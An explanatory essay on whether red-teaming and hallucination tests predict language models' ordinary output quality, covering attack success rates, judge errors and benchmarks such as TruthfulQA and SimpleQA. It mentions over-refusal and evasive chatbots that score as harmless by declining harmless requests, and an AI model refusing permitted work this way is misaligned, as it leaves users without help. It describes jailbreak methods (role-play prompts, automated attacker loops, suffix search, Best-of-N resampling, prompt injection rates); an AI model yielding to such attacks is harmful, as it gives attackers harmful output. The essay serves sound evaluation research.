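# Does adversarial testing for specific failures predict the overall quality of a language model's outputs?

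## What adversarial tests and quality assessments measure

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply, such as an answer, a summary or a piece of code. Its developers assess those replies in two ways. In general quality assessment, they measure how well the model does on a broad range of tasks or on the tasks people ordinarily use it for. In adversarial testing, they choose or search for inputs that are likely to make the model fail. When people or other models search actively, usually changing their approach as they learn what works, the practice is called red teaming. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a survey by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues of how AI companies and researchers do this, says the US military used the term in the 1960s when it modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour.

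Companies treat adversarial tests and quality assessments as complements. OpenAI's *Red teaming*, a guide for developers, recommends ordinary evaluations for measuring whether a system behaves as intended, and red teaming for seeing how it behaves under adversarial, abusive or unexpected inputs. This advice is sensible, but it leaves open how much red-teaming results can tell us about ordinary quality. People often infer quality from such results anyway, judging a model to be bad because it invented court cases during testing, or good because it withstood a month of attacks.

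SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, tests for hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. It consists of a few thousand short factual questions, each with a single right answer. The question writers kept only questions that at least one existing OpenAI model had got wrong, so the test is adversarial even though nothing in it looks like an attack. MaliciousInstruct, a harmful-content test, looks more like an attack because it consists of 100 requests for help with things like fraud and hacking. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran those requests repeatedly under different settings for how randomly a model picks its words. A judge, meaning the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure, then marked the replies. The attack success rate is the share of attempts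 that succeeded.

The most familiar measure of general quality is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. MMLU, an older benchmark, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to chemistry. Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, ranks models by human preference. Visitors type any request, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Production traffic, the conversations that users have with a released model, is the closest to ordinary use. Companies keep most of it private, but WildChat, a public collection, contains about a million conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT.

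Adversarial testing and quality assessment overlap somewhat. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which would also cover much ordinary quality control. Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises and found no agreement on what the activity was for, who should do it or what counted as success. In practice, the two kinds of test differ in where their inputs come from.

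### Failure rates on testers' inputs and on users' inputs

Let x be an input and f(x) the probability that the model's reply to x shows the fault in question. We use a probability because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same input can produce the fault on one try and not on another. A tester can then ask three different questions.

1. Does any input produce the failure? In symbols: is there an x with f(x) > 0? A single transcript is enough to prove that there is. No number of clean transcripts proves that there isn't, since nobody can try every input.
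2. How often does the model fail on the tester's inputs? Let Q(x) be the chance that the tester picks x. The failure rate is then F(Q) = Σ Q(x) f(x), with the sum running over all inputs.
3. How often does the model fail on users' inputs? Let P(x) be the chance that a request from ordinary use is x. The failure rate is F(P) = Σ P(x) f(x).

Red teams traditionally tried to find out whether a model had particular weaknesses. They listed the weaknesses they found and the attacks that exposed them, and developers fixed what they could. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that red teaming now increasingly produces attack success rates. They argue that such a rate is only an estimate of a quantity that depends on the distribution of harmful requests, the criterion for success and the conditions of the attack, and that it has no definite meaning unless these are specified.

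Both sums use the same f and differ only in their weights. A tester can therefore double F(Q) by removing questions the model gets right, without changing the model. Testers build hard tests in roughly this way. A model that gets half of such a test wrong may get far fewer than half of its users' questions wrong, but F(Q) alone is not enough to tell whether it does.

The prompts used in adversarial tests often reflect what was convenient for testers rather than what real attackers would do. Feffer and colleagues describe testers with limited time who kept returning to the same area of risk because harmful outputs were easy to get there, while harder areas may have gone completely untested. The prompts people send in ordinary use differ between products (people ask a coding tool and a companion app different things) and change as users find new things to do with a model. The company that runs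 a model can sample its own traffic, but outsiders mostly have to guess. A general benchmark like MMLU doesn't solve this, since its questions were chosen for breadth instead of difficulty and few people ask a chatbot multiple-choice chemistry questions.

Average quality over P is a fourth quantity, and it is what most people mean when they ask whether a model is good. Let u(x) be the average quality of the model's replies to x, on any scale. Average quality over P is then Σ P(x) u(x). A low F(P) does not guarantee high average quality, because an output can be free of the tested fault and still be poor. If a user asks when a treaty took effect, the reply "I don't know" contains no hallucination but doesn't help the user. Similarly, a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on MaliciousInstruct. A milder form of this behaviour, called over-refusal, is common and consists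 of declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

Failure rates on ordinary and attack-like requests can differ. Suppose, as an invented example, that model A fails on 1% of ordinary requests and 5% of attack-like ones, while model B fails on 3% of ordinary requests and 1% of attack-like ones. Suppose also that one user request in a thousand is attack-like.

| | Model A | Model B |
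|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on attack-like requests, F(Q) | 5% | 1% |
| Failure rate on ordinary requests | 1% | 3% |
| Failure rate over all users' requests, F(P) | 1.004% | 2.998% |

The last row is 0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 5% for A and 0.999 × 3% + 0.001 × 1% for B. B would do much better on an adversarial test, with a fifth of A's failures, but its users would see about three times as many failures as A's. A has the lower overall failure rate as long as fewer than a third of all requests are attack-like, and a share that high would be very unusual for a product.

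B may well be the better model to ship if the attack-like failures are the catastrophic ones, even though it is worse to use on nearly every request. The arithmetic counts every failure equally, but giving someone working instructions for a weapon is far worse than getting a date wrong. Attackers also don't choose their requests at random. Someone who wants a harmful answer will keep trying until they get one, so whether any request produces one matters much more in their case than either average. Adversarial tests are the right tool for these concerns. The example shows only that arithmetic alone can't turn their results into a measure of ordinary quality. The results would be informative about ordinary quality if models that fail more on Q also tended to fail more on P, which is an empirical question.

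### What it would mean to predict quality

"Predict" can mean at least four things here, and a test might manage one of them while failing at the others.

1. Ranking models. Given a dozen models from different companies, does the adversarial test put them in about the same order as a measure of general quality?
2. Direction of change. A developer has last month's version and a new candidate. If the candidate does better on the adversarial test, are its outputs better for users too?
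3. Absolute rate. Can anyone get from the failure rate on Q to the failure rate on P, as an actual percentage?
4. Failures of another kind. If a model invents facts under testing, should its developer also expect it to flatter users, or to help with crimes?

To compare how two measures rank the same models, researchers usually report a rank correlation, a number from -1 to 1. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, -1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if knowing one order helps little in predicting the other. The most common version is Spearman's, which equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) when there are no ties, where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's places in the two orders. For example, if five models rank first to fifth on general quality, the same five might rank second, first, third, fifth and fourth on an adversarial test. The squared differences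 are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, which add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

Although a rank correlation of 0.8 would count as strong in most fields, the test reversed the top two models and the bottom two, so it misordered two of the four neighbouring pairs. A developer choosing between last month's version and this month's is nearly always comparing neighbours. A test can therefore be quite good at telling a weak model from a strong one and still be little use for deciding whether to release an update.

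The same applies to updates. If the developer of model A removed all of its failures on attack-like requests, its failure rate on the adversarial test would fall from 5% to zero, but the failure rate for users would fall only from 1.004% to 0.999%, which nobody would notice. If the same update raised the failure rate on ordinary requests from 1% to 1.1%, about 1.1% of users' requests would fail. Users would be worse off than before the update, even though the failure rate on the adversarial test would still be zero.

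Rank correlation also doesn't show whether failure rates on the test match those in real use. If every model failed ten times as often on the test as in real use, the correlation would be 1, but anyone who read the test's percentages as forecasts would be wrong by a factor of ten. That error would be easy to correct if someone had measured the factor and it stayed the same for the next model. Predicting a different kind of failure is a separate problem, because it involves two faults and so two different functions f, which the definitions don't relate. Both faults might still be common in the same models if careless training produces both, or reducing one might increase the other, as when a developer stops a model from giving harmful answers by making it refuse too much.

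### Debug testing and operational testing

In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) distinguished two kinds of software testing. In debug testing, the tester looks for defects so that they can be removed. In operational testing, the tester draws inputs from the distribution expected in use and waits for failures. In the notation above, debug testing samples from Q and operational testing from P. (The paper uses V for the tester's distribution and Q for the users'.) If the tests come from the users' distribution, the share that fail is a direct estimate of the failure rate in use. Frankl and colleagues point out that if the tests come from any other distribution, the chance of a failure in testing has no necessary relation to the chance of one in use.

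Frankl and colleagues then asked which method leaves the better program once developers have fixed everything it found. Suppose that a program's failures lie in separate regions of the input space and that each fix removes a whole region. A region that users hit with probability p per input, and the debug tester with probability q, survives T debug tests with probability (1 − q)^T. On average, it therefore still contributes p(1 − q)^T to the users' failure rate. Under operational testing, the figure is p(1 − p)^T. If q is larger than p for every region, as most testers presumably believe is true of their own testing, debug testing leaves the better program. But when the tester is good at finding regions where p is tiny, developers keep fixing bugs and the program hardly improves. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare".

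In one of their worked cases, a debug tester is far more likely than an operational tester to find a failure, but less likely to reach the reliability target. The program has one big failure region, which users hit on 1% of inputs, and five small ones at 0.1% each. The total failure rate is 1.5%, and the goal is to reduce it to 1%. The debug tester runs six tests, one aimed at each region, with a 50% chance of finding each small region and a 1% chance of finding the big one. This gives a 97% chance of finding at least one failure, against 9% for six operational tests. But the chance of reaching the goal is 4% for the debug tester and 6% for the operational one. The debug tester still leaves a slightly lower failure rate on average (1.24% against 1.44%). Where failures in use are already extremely rare, operational tests will almost never hit one, so only debug testing has much chance of improving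 the program further. However, debug testing can't demonstrate how reliable the program has become.

The model probably overstates the benefit of debug testing for language models, because it assumes that a fix removes the failures in one region and creates none elsewhere. Developers often repair a language model by training it further, which can change its replies to inputs unrelated to the fault.

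The evidence from real software is messier than the theory. Fenton and Ohlsson (2000), in *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, followed two releases of a large commercial system and compared the faults that testers found in each module before release with those that appeared afterwards. The modules with the most faults before release were among those with the fewest after it, and vice versa. In the two releases, 93% and 77% of the pre-release faults were in modules that showed no faults after release. Fenton, in *Software Metrics*, concluded that a count of pre-release faults relative to a module's size was "worse than nothing" for judging its quality, since a high count more likely meant thorough testing than bad code. Fenton and Ohlsson had no data on how much testing each module had received, so this explanation was a guess, though a very plausible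 one. They warned that for the same reason their result was not a general law.

The warning was justified. In *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*, Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013) repeated the study on five releases of a telephone switching product and found the opposite. Modules with many faults in early testing tended to have many later. Modules with no later faults contained between 2% and 26% of the pre-release faults, compared with 13% to 36% in an earlier replication on three other projects. The later faults in the five-release study came only from tests at the installation site, not from actual operation, but Galinac Grbac and colleagues point out that including faults from operation could only have lowered their percentages.

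So a high fault count in testing can be a sign of either poor software or thorough testing. Galinac Grbac and colleagues also mention a project in which 94% of the faults in the field came from modules that had not looked fault-prone in testing. The next project, with the same developers and tools, did not repeat the pattern, and the researchers who studied both attributed the difference to how much effort had gone into review and testing. A red team's count of successful attacks is ambiguous in the same way. Forty successful attacks could mean a weak model, or an ordinary model and a very good red team that had a month to work on it.

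## How red teams find failures and what their success rates mean

### Anthropic's 2022 campaign

In 2022 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published 38,961 attacks on its own chatbots. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company recruited 324 people in the US, nearly all of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, and paid most of them between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations. Their job was to "make the AI behave badly", usually within about four turns. They chose their own topics and decided for themselves what counted as harmful.

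At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave them twice as many chances to catch a bad reply. After the conversation, they rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Anthropic also used the workers' choices to train a separate model to score replies for harmlessness, and gave each conversation the score of its lowest-scoring reply.

The workers attacked four types of chatbot, each in three sizes from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The plain models had one sample conversation to imitate, while the prompted models had 14, all showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The rejection-sampling models wrote 16 replies at every turn and showed the worker only the two with the best harmlessness scores. Anthropic trained the fourth type with reinforcement learning from human feedback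 (RLHF), which here meant training the model to write replies that the scoring model rated highly.

The rejection-sampling models were the hardest to attack at every size. Ganguli and colleagues thought this was because the models tended to be evasive, so at least part of their good result came from not answering. Larger RLHF models were harder to attack by the harmlessness score, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The score probably makes the RLHF models look a little better than they were, since their training aimed to raise it.

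The prompted models were no harder to attack than the plain ones. This was surprising because in Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed prompts, the 14 sample conversations had made models less toxic, especially the largest. So the two methods gave conflicting results on whether the same change made models safer. Ganguli and colleagues suggest this was because the fixed prompts were less adversarial than a person in conversation.

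Overall, the workers reported success in about 35% of attacks, but this rate is hard to interpret. Nearly half of the attacks were on a single chatbot, the largest prompted model, because Anthropic wanted training data from it. About 50 workers produced 80% of the attacks, and some saved time by putting new words into the same template. Three reviewers later re-rated 1,000 of the conversations. Agreement on whether an attack had succeeded was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

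The workers also missed a kind of attack that Anthropic's own staff found. The staff could get harmful replies from the RLHF model by asking it to play a malevolent character, and the published attacks contain no examples of this. Ganguli and colleagues did find that the differences between chatbots weren't explained by a few prolific or unusually skilled workers. The campaign is therefore decent evidence about which chatbots were easier to attack, but poor evidence about how often any of them would have said something harmful to an ordinary user.

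### The automated loop

Having people hold tens of thousands of conversations is slow and expensive, so researchers use other models for much of the work. A typical automated attack goes as follows.

1. A person sets a goal, such as getting the target model to explain how to commit a particular crime.
2. An attacker model writes a prompt intended to achieve the goal.
3. The target model replies.
4. A judge, usually another model, scores the reply.
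5. If the score is too low, the attacker model receives the reply and the score and writes a new prompt. The loop repeats until the judge reports a success or the budget runs out.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, report that one well-known attack of this kind uses up to 60 replies each from the attacker, the target and the judge for every goal. Some methods use no attacker model. One searches for a string of characters that makes the target more likely to comply when added to the request. With its usual settings, it runs the target model 256,000 times per request. Another, Best-of-N, makes small random changes to the request and tries again, up to 10,000 times.

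Many of these methods use the same judge to guide the search and to count its successes, so a search can succeed by finding replies that the judge flags by mistake.

Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that the team first worked entirely by hand and later added PyRIT, its own open-source program. PyRIT supplies prompts, runs attacks like the one above and scores the replies. People still decide which risks to look for and judge replies that take expertise to assess. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models were good enough judges for simple tasks, like spotting hate speech, but were less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri also uses one model to test another, by simulating whole situations for it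 to respond to.

By 2026 developers were publishing the results of several kinds of adversarial test side by side. In a June 2026 report on a new model, Anthropic gave separate results for single harmful requests, single harmless requests, longer conversations, outside red teams, attackers that adapt, and a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find. The company also uses such tests to compare its models. That month it reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page.

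### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that published studies often don't support conclusions such as that a model with an attack success rate of 40% is safer than one with a rate of 65%. They treat the observed rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, just as the survival rate in a drug trial is an estimate for future patients. It would be a mistake to judge a new drug by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old drug's three-year rate, however many patients were in the trial. They think researchers often make the equivalent mistake with attacks.

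The underlying probability depends on what they call the threat model, which combines the attackers' goals, the criterion for success and the conditions of the attack. Two rates are comparable if their underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures the probability it is supposed to (measurement validity).

Their main example of incoherence is a study of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, in which Huang and colleagues reported that their new attack worked on 89% of requests and an established one on 31%. The new attack only changed the settings for how the model picks its words. But it collected 392 replies to each request and used a scoring model to select the most harmful, whereas the established attack got one reply. If every reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is 98%.

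If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With a 2% chance per attempt and 50 attempts, this is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A report could accurately give either 2% or 64% as the success rate of the same attack on the same model.

The 64% figure assumes that every request has the same 2% chance of working on each attempt. Suppose instead that 2 out of 100 requests always work and the other 98 never do. The success rate is then 2% after one attempt and still 2% after 50. Converting a single-attempt rate into a 50-attempt rate therefore requires knowing how the successes are spread across requests, which an average doesn't show.

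Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of this spread when they put the 100 MaliciousInstruct requests to Llama 2 models, 49 times under each of 51 settings. For the 13-billion-parameter chat model, the rate for a single attempt stayed at around 20% except at the most random settings. But the share of requests that worked at least once in 49 attempts climbed as the settings became more random. Greater randomness made many requests less likely to work on any given attempt, while moving others from practically no chance to a small one, and over 49 attempts a small chance adds up. (In the smaller chat model, the single-attempt rate rose more noticeably as well.)

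Researchers also tried simply sending each plain request 50 times, with the model's sampling set to be very random. On 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 attack methods, this worked at least once for 83% of requests to the smaller Llama 2 chat model. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88% on that model, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Even so, the result suggests that some of the more elaborate methods' reported success came from the number of attempts.

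Developers have started to report how success rates change with the number of attempts. VentureBeat reviewed the figures Anthropic published in February 2026 for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate for 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, it was 0%.

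If those attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rate would have passed 78.6% before the tenth attempt and reached nearly 100% long before the 200th. Probably some test situations were much harder to attack than others, or the later attempts were too similar to the earlier ones. Either way, the single-attempt rate would have been a bad guide to the 200-attempt rate, and a programmer could have learned little from either about the coding environment.

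### Errors by the judge

*Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated security testing, describes a red-teaming program that reported many successful attacks. When people read the transcripts, they found that most of these were refusals that the judge had counted as successes because it matched words in the harmful requests they quoted. The paper also shows that such a judge will produce mostly false alarms whenever real failures are rare.

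Suppose a judge catches 90% of real failures but also flags 30% of good replies, which the paper gives as roughly typical of simple pattern-matching judges. Suppose also that 5% of replies are real failures. The judge would then sort 1,000 replies like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Good replies | 285 | 665 | 950 |
| Total | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |

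Only 45 of the 330 flagged replies are real failures, so about 14% of the judge's flags are correct. The reported attack success rate would be 33%, more than six times the true rate. If t is the true rate, c the share of real failures that the judge catches, and w the share of good replies that it wrongly flags, the reported rate is on average ct + w(1 − t). When t is small, the second term can easily be larger than the first.

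A second judge can make the flags more reliable. Suppose it checks the 330 flagged replies, catching 85% of failures and wrongly flagging 10% of good replies. The share of correct flags then rises to 57%, but the two judges together miss about 12 of the 50 real failures, while the first alone missed 5. This calculation assumes that the judges make unrelated mistakes. *Agentic Security* warns that two prompts to the same underlying model are in effect one judge, because they tend to be wrong about the same replies.

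The same paper describes an error in the opposite direction. Many testing programs count an attack as failed if the judge couldn't score the attempt, for example because the reply was cut short or the model's provider blocked it. The paper argues that the attack was more likely to be working in these attempts than in others, so counting them as failures makes the target look safer than it is.

Beyer and colleagues point out that false alarms become more serious when an attack makes many attempts, because every extra reply is another chance for the judge to be wrong. Suppose a model never produces a harmful reply, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its replies. If the judge's errors are independent, 50 attempts per request will give an attack success rate of 64%, the same as if the model failed 2% of the time and the judge made no errors.

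These calculations use assumed error rates. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured actual ones by comparing four judge models with 6,642 human labels on replies that five attack methods had drawn from four open models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were right only slightly more often than a coin flip would be. Best-of-N, which makes thousands of attempts, gained the most from false alarms. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks and the lowest after correction. On some kinds of request, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently wrong, so adding more judges may not fix the problem.

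The four judges would have done much better over all replies than the coin-flip result suggests. People labelled only the replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that make up most replies and that almost any judge gets right. However, an attack success rate counts flagged replies, so accuracy on them matters a great deal.

If a judge made the same errors on every model, its reported failure rates would be wrong but might still put the models in the right order. Chouldechova and colleagues show that when a judge's errors differ between models, it can report different rates for models that fail equally often. Suppose that two models each fail on half of all requests, and that a judge is right 80% of the time on both. If it catches 90% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its good replies, it will report a failure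 rate of 60%. If it catches 76% of the second model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its good replies, it will report 46%, a 14-point difference that comes entirely from the judge's errors.

In practice, the choice of judge can change which model appears safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which attack success rates were 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the judge used fixed rules, but 64% and 36% when the judge was ChatGPT. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million replies and found that success rates differed by as much as 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models.

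Harmless requests in the test set can also inflate success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the 160 supposedly harmful requests in the comparison of 17 attacks and found a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten requests under "political activities", they thought answering would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy in one case, arguably in seven and not in two. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% for that category on two OpenAI models and presented this as evidence of a weakness in the models, but many of those successes were probably reasonable questions that the models answered.

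Finally, many test sets are small. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if 75 out of 150 requests succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. They also attacked one model under several reasonable technical setups, which differed in details such as arithmetic precision, and got success rates from 71% to 85%. A difference of a few points between two models tested in different papers therefore means very little.

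### Discovery or measurement

One response to these problems is to use red teams to discover failures and leave measurement to other tests. The review by Feffer and colleagues gives this some support, because in all six exercises they examined, the red team exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But none of the exercises appeared to aim at a comprehensive measure of risk, and none led a company to withhold the model.

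Microsoft's red team takes a similar view. One of the eight lessons in its paper is that "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking". Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a benchmark can only measure harms that someone has already thought of. In one example, they connected a language model to software for recognising and producing speech, to find out whether the combination could run a telephone scam from start to finish. Existing benchmarks would have been little help in testing this new use of the model.

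Bullwinkel and colleagues also describe red-team work that is much closer to ordinary use, in which the team sometimes plays users with no bad intentions, including people in distress or grieving, and looks for replies that could hurt them. They think a harmful reply is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it by accident than when an attacker elicits it deliberately. A red team that plays ordinary users will tend to find failures that matter for general quality. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues add that when a prompt produces a harmful reply, the team may not know how likely that prompt, or a similar one, is to produce another.

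Their tests of Microsoft's Phi-3 models give a reason not to treat a successful attack as a sign of a generally poor model. The larger models were generally better at following instructions, which makes a model more useful. They suggest this may also make it easier to manipulate, since an attack is itself a set of instructions. Similarly, a larger model may comply with a malicious request written in code, while a smaller one is unaffected because it can't read the code.

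Those who defend the success rates don't dispute these points. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that some red teaming serves as an "existence proof" and needs no success rate. When a study does report one, they want it to state the threat model, define the underlying probability, check that the requests are really harmful, and give the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) adds that the strength of the evidence from a test with no failures also depends on the test procedure.

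Beyer and colleagues criticize current practice but also give reasons to tolerate some of its flaws. They argue that small test sets need fewer resources and can still detect large differences, and that image generation research progressed rapidly while using measures that disagreed with human perception. This is a fair point about research, where later work can correct an error, but it is less reassuring for a company about to decide whether to release a model.

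Discovery and measurement can be two stages of the same work, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Microsoft's red team suspected that an image generator had a gender bias, so it wrote prompts that mentioned people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving their sex. It ran each prompt 50 times and counted the men and women in the pictures. Once a red team has found a failure, a developer can likewise measure how often it occurs in two versions of a model, using the same requests, the same number of attempts and the same judge, whose accuracy has been checked. The rates are good evidence about whether the new version resists those attacks better.

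These success rates still aren't failure rates for users, because the requests come from the testers. Chouldechova and colleagues explain that comparing success rates for different kinds of requests, such as those about crime and adult content, is normally meaningless because one set may be harder than the other. But if both sets come from harmful requests that people really sent to a released system, the difference shows which kind the system is more likely to comply with in real use. Beyer and colleagues suggest picking such requests out of WildChat by hand, because the common test sets consist mostly of short, repetitive requests in English.

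## Hallucination tests built from questions models get wrong

Hallucination tests avoid some of the problems with attack success rates. A factual question usually has an answer that a judge can look up, and testers normally count one reply per question instead of the worst of fifty replies. But testers still look for questions that current models get wrong, since a test that every model passes can't separate good models from bad ones. This choice affects what the scores mean, often in ways that only show up when later models are tested.

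### TruthfulQA and popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests for false statements that language models learn from people. Models first learn by predicting human writing, which contains many false claims, so a model that predicts it well may repeat that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues called these errors imitative falsehoods and expected them to become more common as models grew, because larger models imitate their training text better.

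TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers first wrote questions that they thought some people would get wrong and tested them on the largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. They removed the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned about GPT-3's mistakes to write another 380 questions, which they didn't test on the model.

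The largest GPT-3 model gave true answers to 20% of the questions, compared with 37% for the smallest, which had 350 million parameters. In the open GPT-Neo/J family, the figure fell from 44% for the smallest model to 27% for the largest. A person with internet access and about two minutes per question got 94%. Larger models did better on most other language tasks at the time, so this failure test seemed to contradict the usual measures of quality.

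The result is less striking because Lin and colleagues counted "I have no comment" as a true answer. They also recorded whether each answer was informative, and the largest GPT-3 gave far fewer empty answers than the smallest but repeated more myths. True but uninformative answers fell from about 23% for the smallest model to 2% for the largest. Answers that were both true and informative rose slightly, from 14% to 18%, while answers that were informative but false rose from about 59% to 79%.

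Lin and colleagues tested whether the myths caused the wrong answers by changing one to three words in each question. GPT-3 wrongly said that fortune cookies originated in China, but it correctly answered the same question about chocolate chip cookies. Larger models did better than smaller ones on the altered questions, so the style of the questions can't explain why larger models did worse on the originals. Lin and colleagues also warned that the scores might over- or underestimate how truthful a model would be in use, because the questions didn't come from a deployed system.

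### How TruthfulQA became a measure of ability

By 2024, more capable models tended to score better on TruthfulQA. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared TruthfulQA results with a capability score, a single number summarising a model's results on many general benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.812 across chat models and 0.697 across base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet been trained further to be useful assistants.

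For comparison, the general benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. That comparison slightly exaggerates TruthfulQA's link to ability, because a score that combines many benchmarks is less noisy than any single one and so easier to correlate with. Even so, 81.2% is high for a test that is supposed to measure something other than ability. Ren and colleagues worry that a developer could train a more capable model in the usual way and then advertise its TruthfulQA score as progress on safety.

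The TruthfulQA team gave an explanation in *New improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a post from January 2025. To do well on the test, a model has to know the truth and be inclined to state it rather than a popular myth. In 2021, hardly any models had been trained to have that inclination. Since then, developers have trained nearly all chat models to be truthful, and if they have all succeeded about equally, most of the remaining differences in scores will come from knowledge.

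This invented example uses three models. For simplicity, each model's score is the share of answers it has learned multiplied by how often it states the true answer when it has learned it.

| | Knows the truth | States it, before training for truthfulness | Score before | States it, after training | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 50% | 60% | 30% | 90% | 45% |
| Medium model | 70% | 40% | 28% | 90% | 63% |
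| Large model | 90% | 30% | 27% | 90% | 81% |

The ranking has reversed, although the questions and each model's knowledge are unchanged. A failure test can turn into an ability test in this way whenever developers fix the failure to about the same degree in every model. TruthfulQA would then be quite a good predictor of how models rank on general quality, because it would largely have stopped measuring the failure it was built to find.

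This explanation works well for chat models but not for base models, which haven't had the training. The TruthfulQA team reports that the 2021 trend has disappeared in base models too, at least on the multiple-choice version, though they still score well below chat models of similar ability. One possible cause is contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence of this for TruthfulQA. Larger models tend to memorize more of their training data, so contamination would probably help them most.

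TruthfulQA's headline results in 2021 came from people judging written answers, but most researchers now use a multiple-choice version, which is much easier to score. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner showed that a few simple rules could get 79.6% on this version without using the questions. Several of the wrong options were often paraphrases of each other, so picking the odd one out worked well. The TruthfulQA team responded with a version that has only one right and one wrong answer per question. They also found that nearly all models did better with two options than with more, which suggests that models hadn't been using the trick much.

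The two-option version has a similar weakness. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a program that uses only six surface features of an answer, such as its length and whether it opens with "No", and picks the true answer 68.9% of the time. The researchers then removed the pairs that most gave away the answer, leaving 476 of 790. On the remaining pairs, 14 open models ranked in nearly the same order as before, with a rank correlation of 0.915. So the shortcuts make a given score hard to interpret, but they probably haven't affected the rankings much.

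Researchers still use the test. *TriEval* (2026) uses the multiple-choice score as its measure of truthfulness, which is questionable if the score mostly reflects ability. *CHORD* (2026) makes better use of the test by trying out a method for detecting hallucinations on its questions, which have known right and wrong answers.

### Selecting questions that one model missed

SimpleQA is also built from models' mistakes, but its questions are about obscure facts instead of myths, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The question writers tried each of its 4,326 questions on four OpenAI models, usually versions of GPT-4 (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*).

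Selecting questions this way lowers the scores of the models used for the selection more than those of other models. Suppose an old model, its successor trained on much the same data, and a rival from another company each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and testers keep only the 300 that the old model misses. The old model then scores zero on the test. The successor shares 670 correct answers with the old model, so it gets 30 of the 300 right. The rival shares only 600, so it gets 100 right.

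| | Right answers on all 1,000 questions | Right answers on the 300 kept |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, used for selection | 700 (70%) | 0 (0%) |
| Successor from the same company | 700 (70%) | 30 (10%) |
| Rival from another company | 700 (70%) | 100 (33%) |

All three models are equally good, but the old model's developer would see a false improvement from 0% to 10%, and the rival would seem far ahead of both. The successor shares more of the old model's gaps than the rival does, so the test distorts the comparison between the successor and the rival even though the testers used neither to choose the questions.

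Real selection is usually milder. The old model would get some of the 300 right if asked again, and SimpleQA's questions needed only one wrong answer out of four to be included. OpenAI's GPT-4o still got 38% of the final questions right, more than any Claude model in the same comparison. Wei and colleagues took Claude's low scores to mean that the questions were hard for models in general. That seems right, but we still don't know how much the selection lowered GPT-4o's score. Its lead over Claude was probably larger than the test showed. OpenAI's next model, o1-preview, scored 43%, and part of that gain may have come from the selection.

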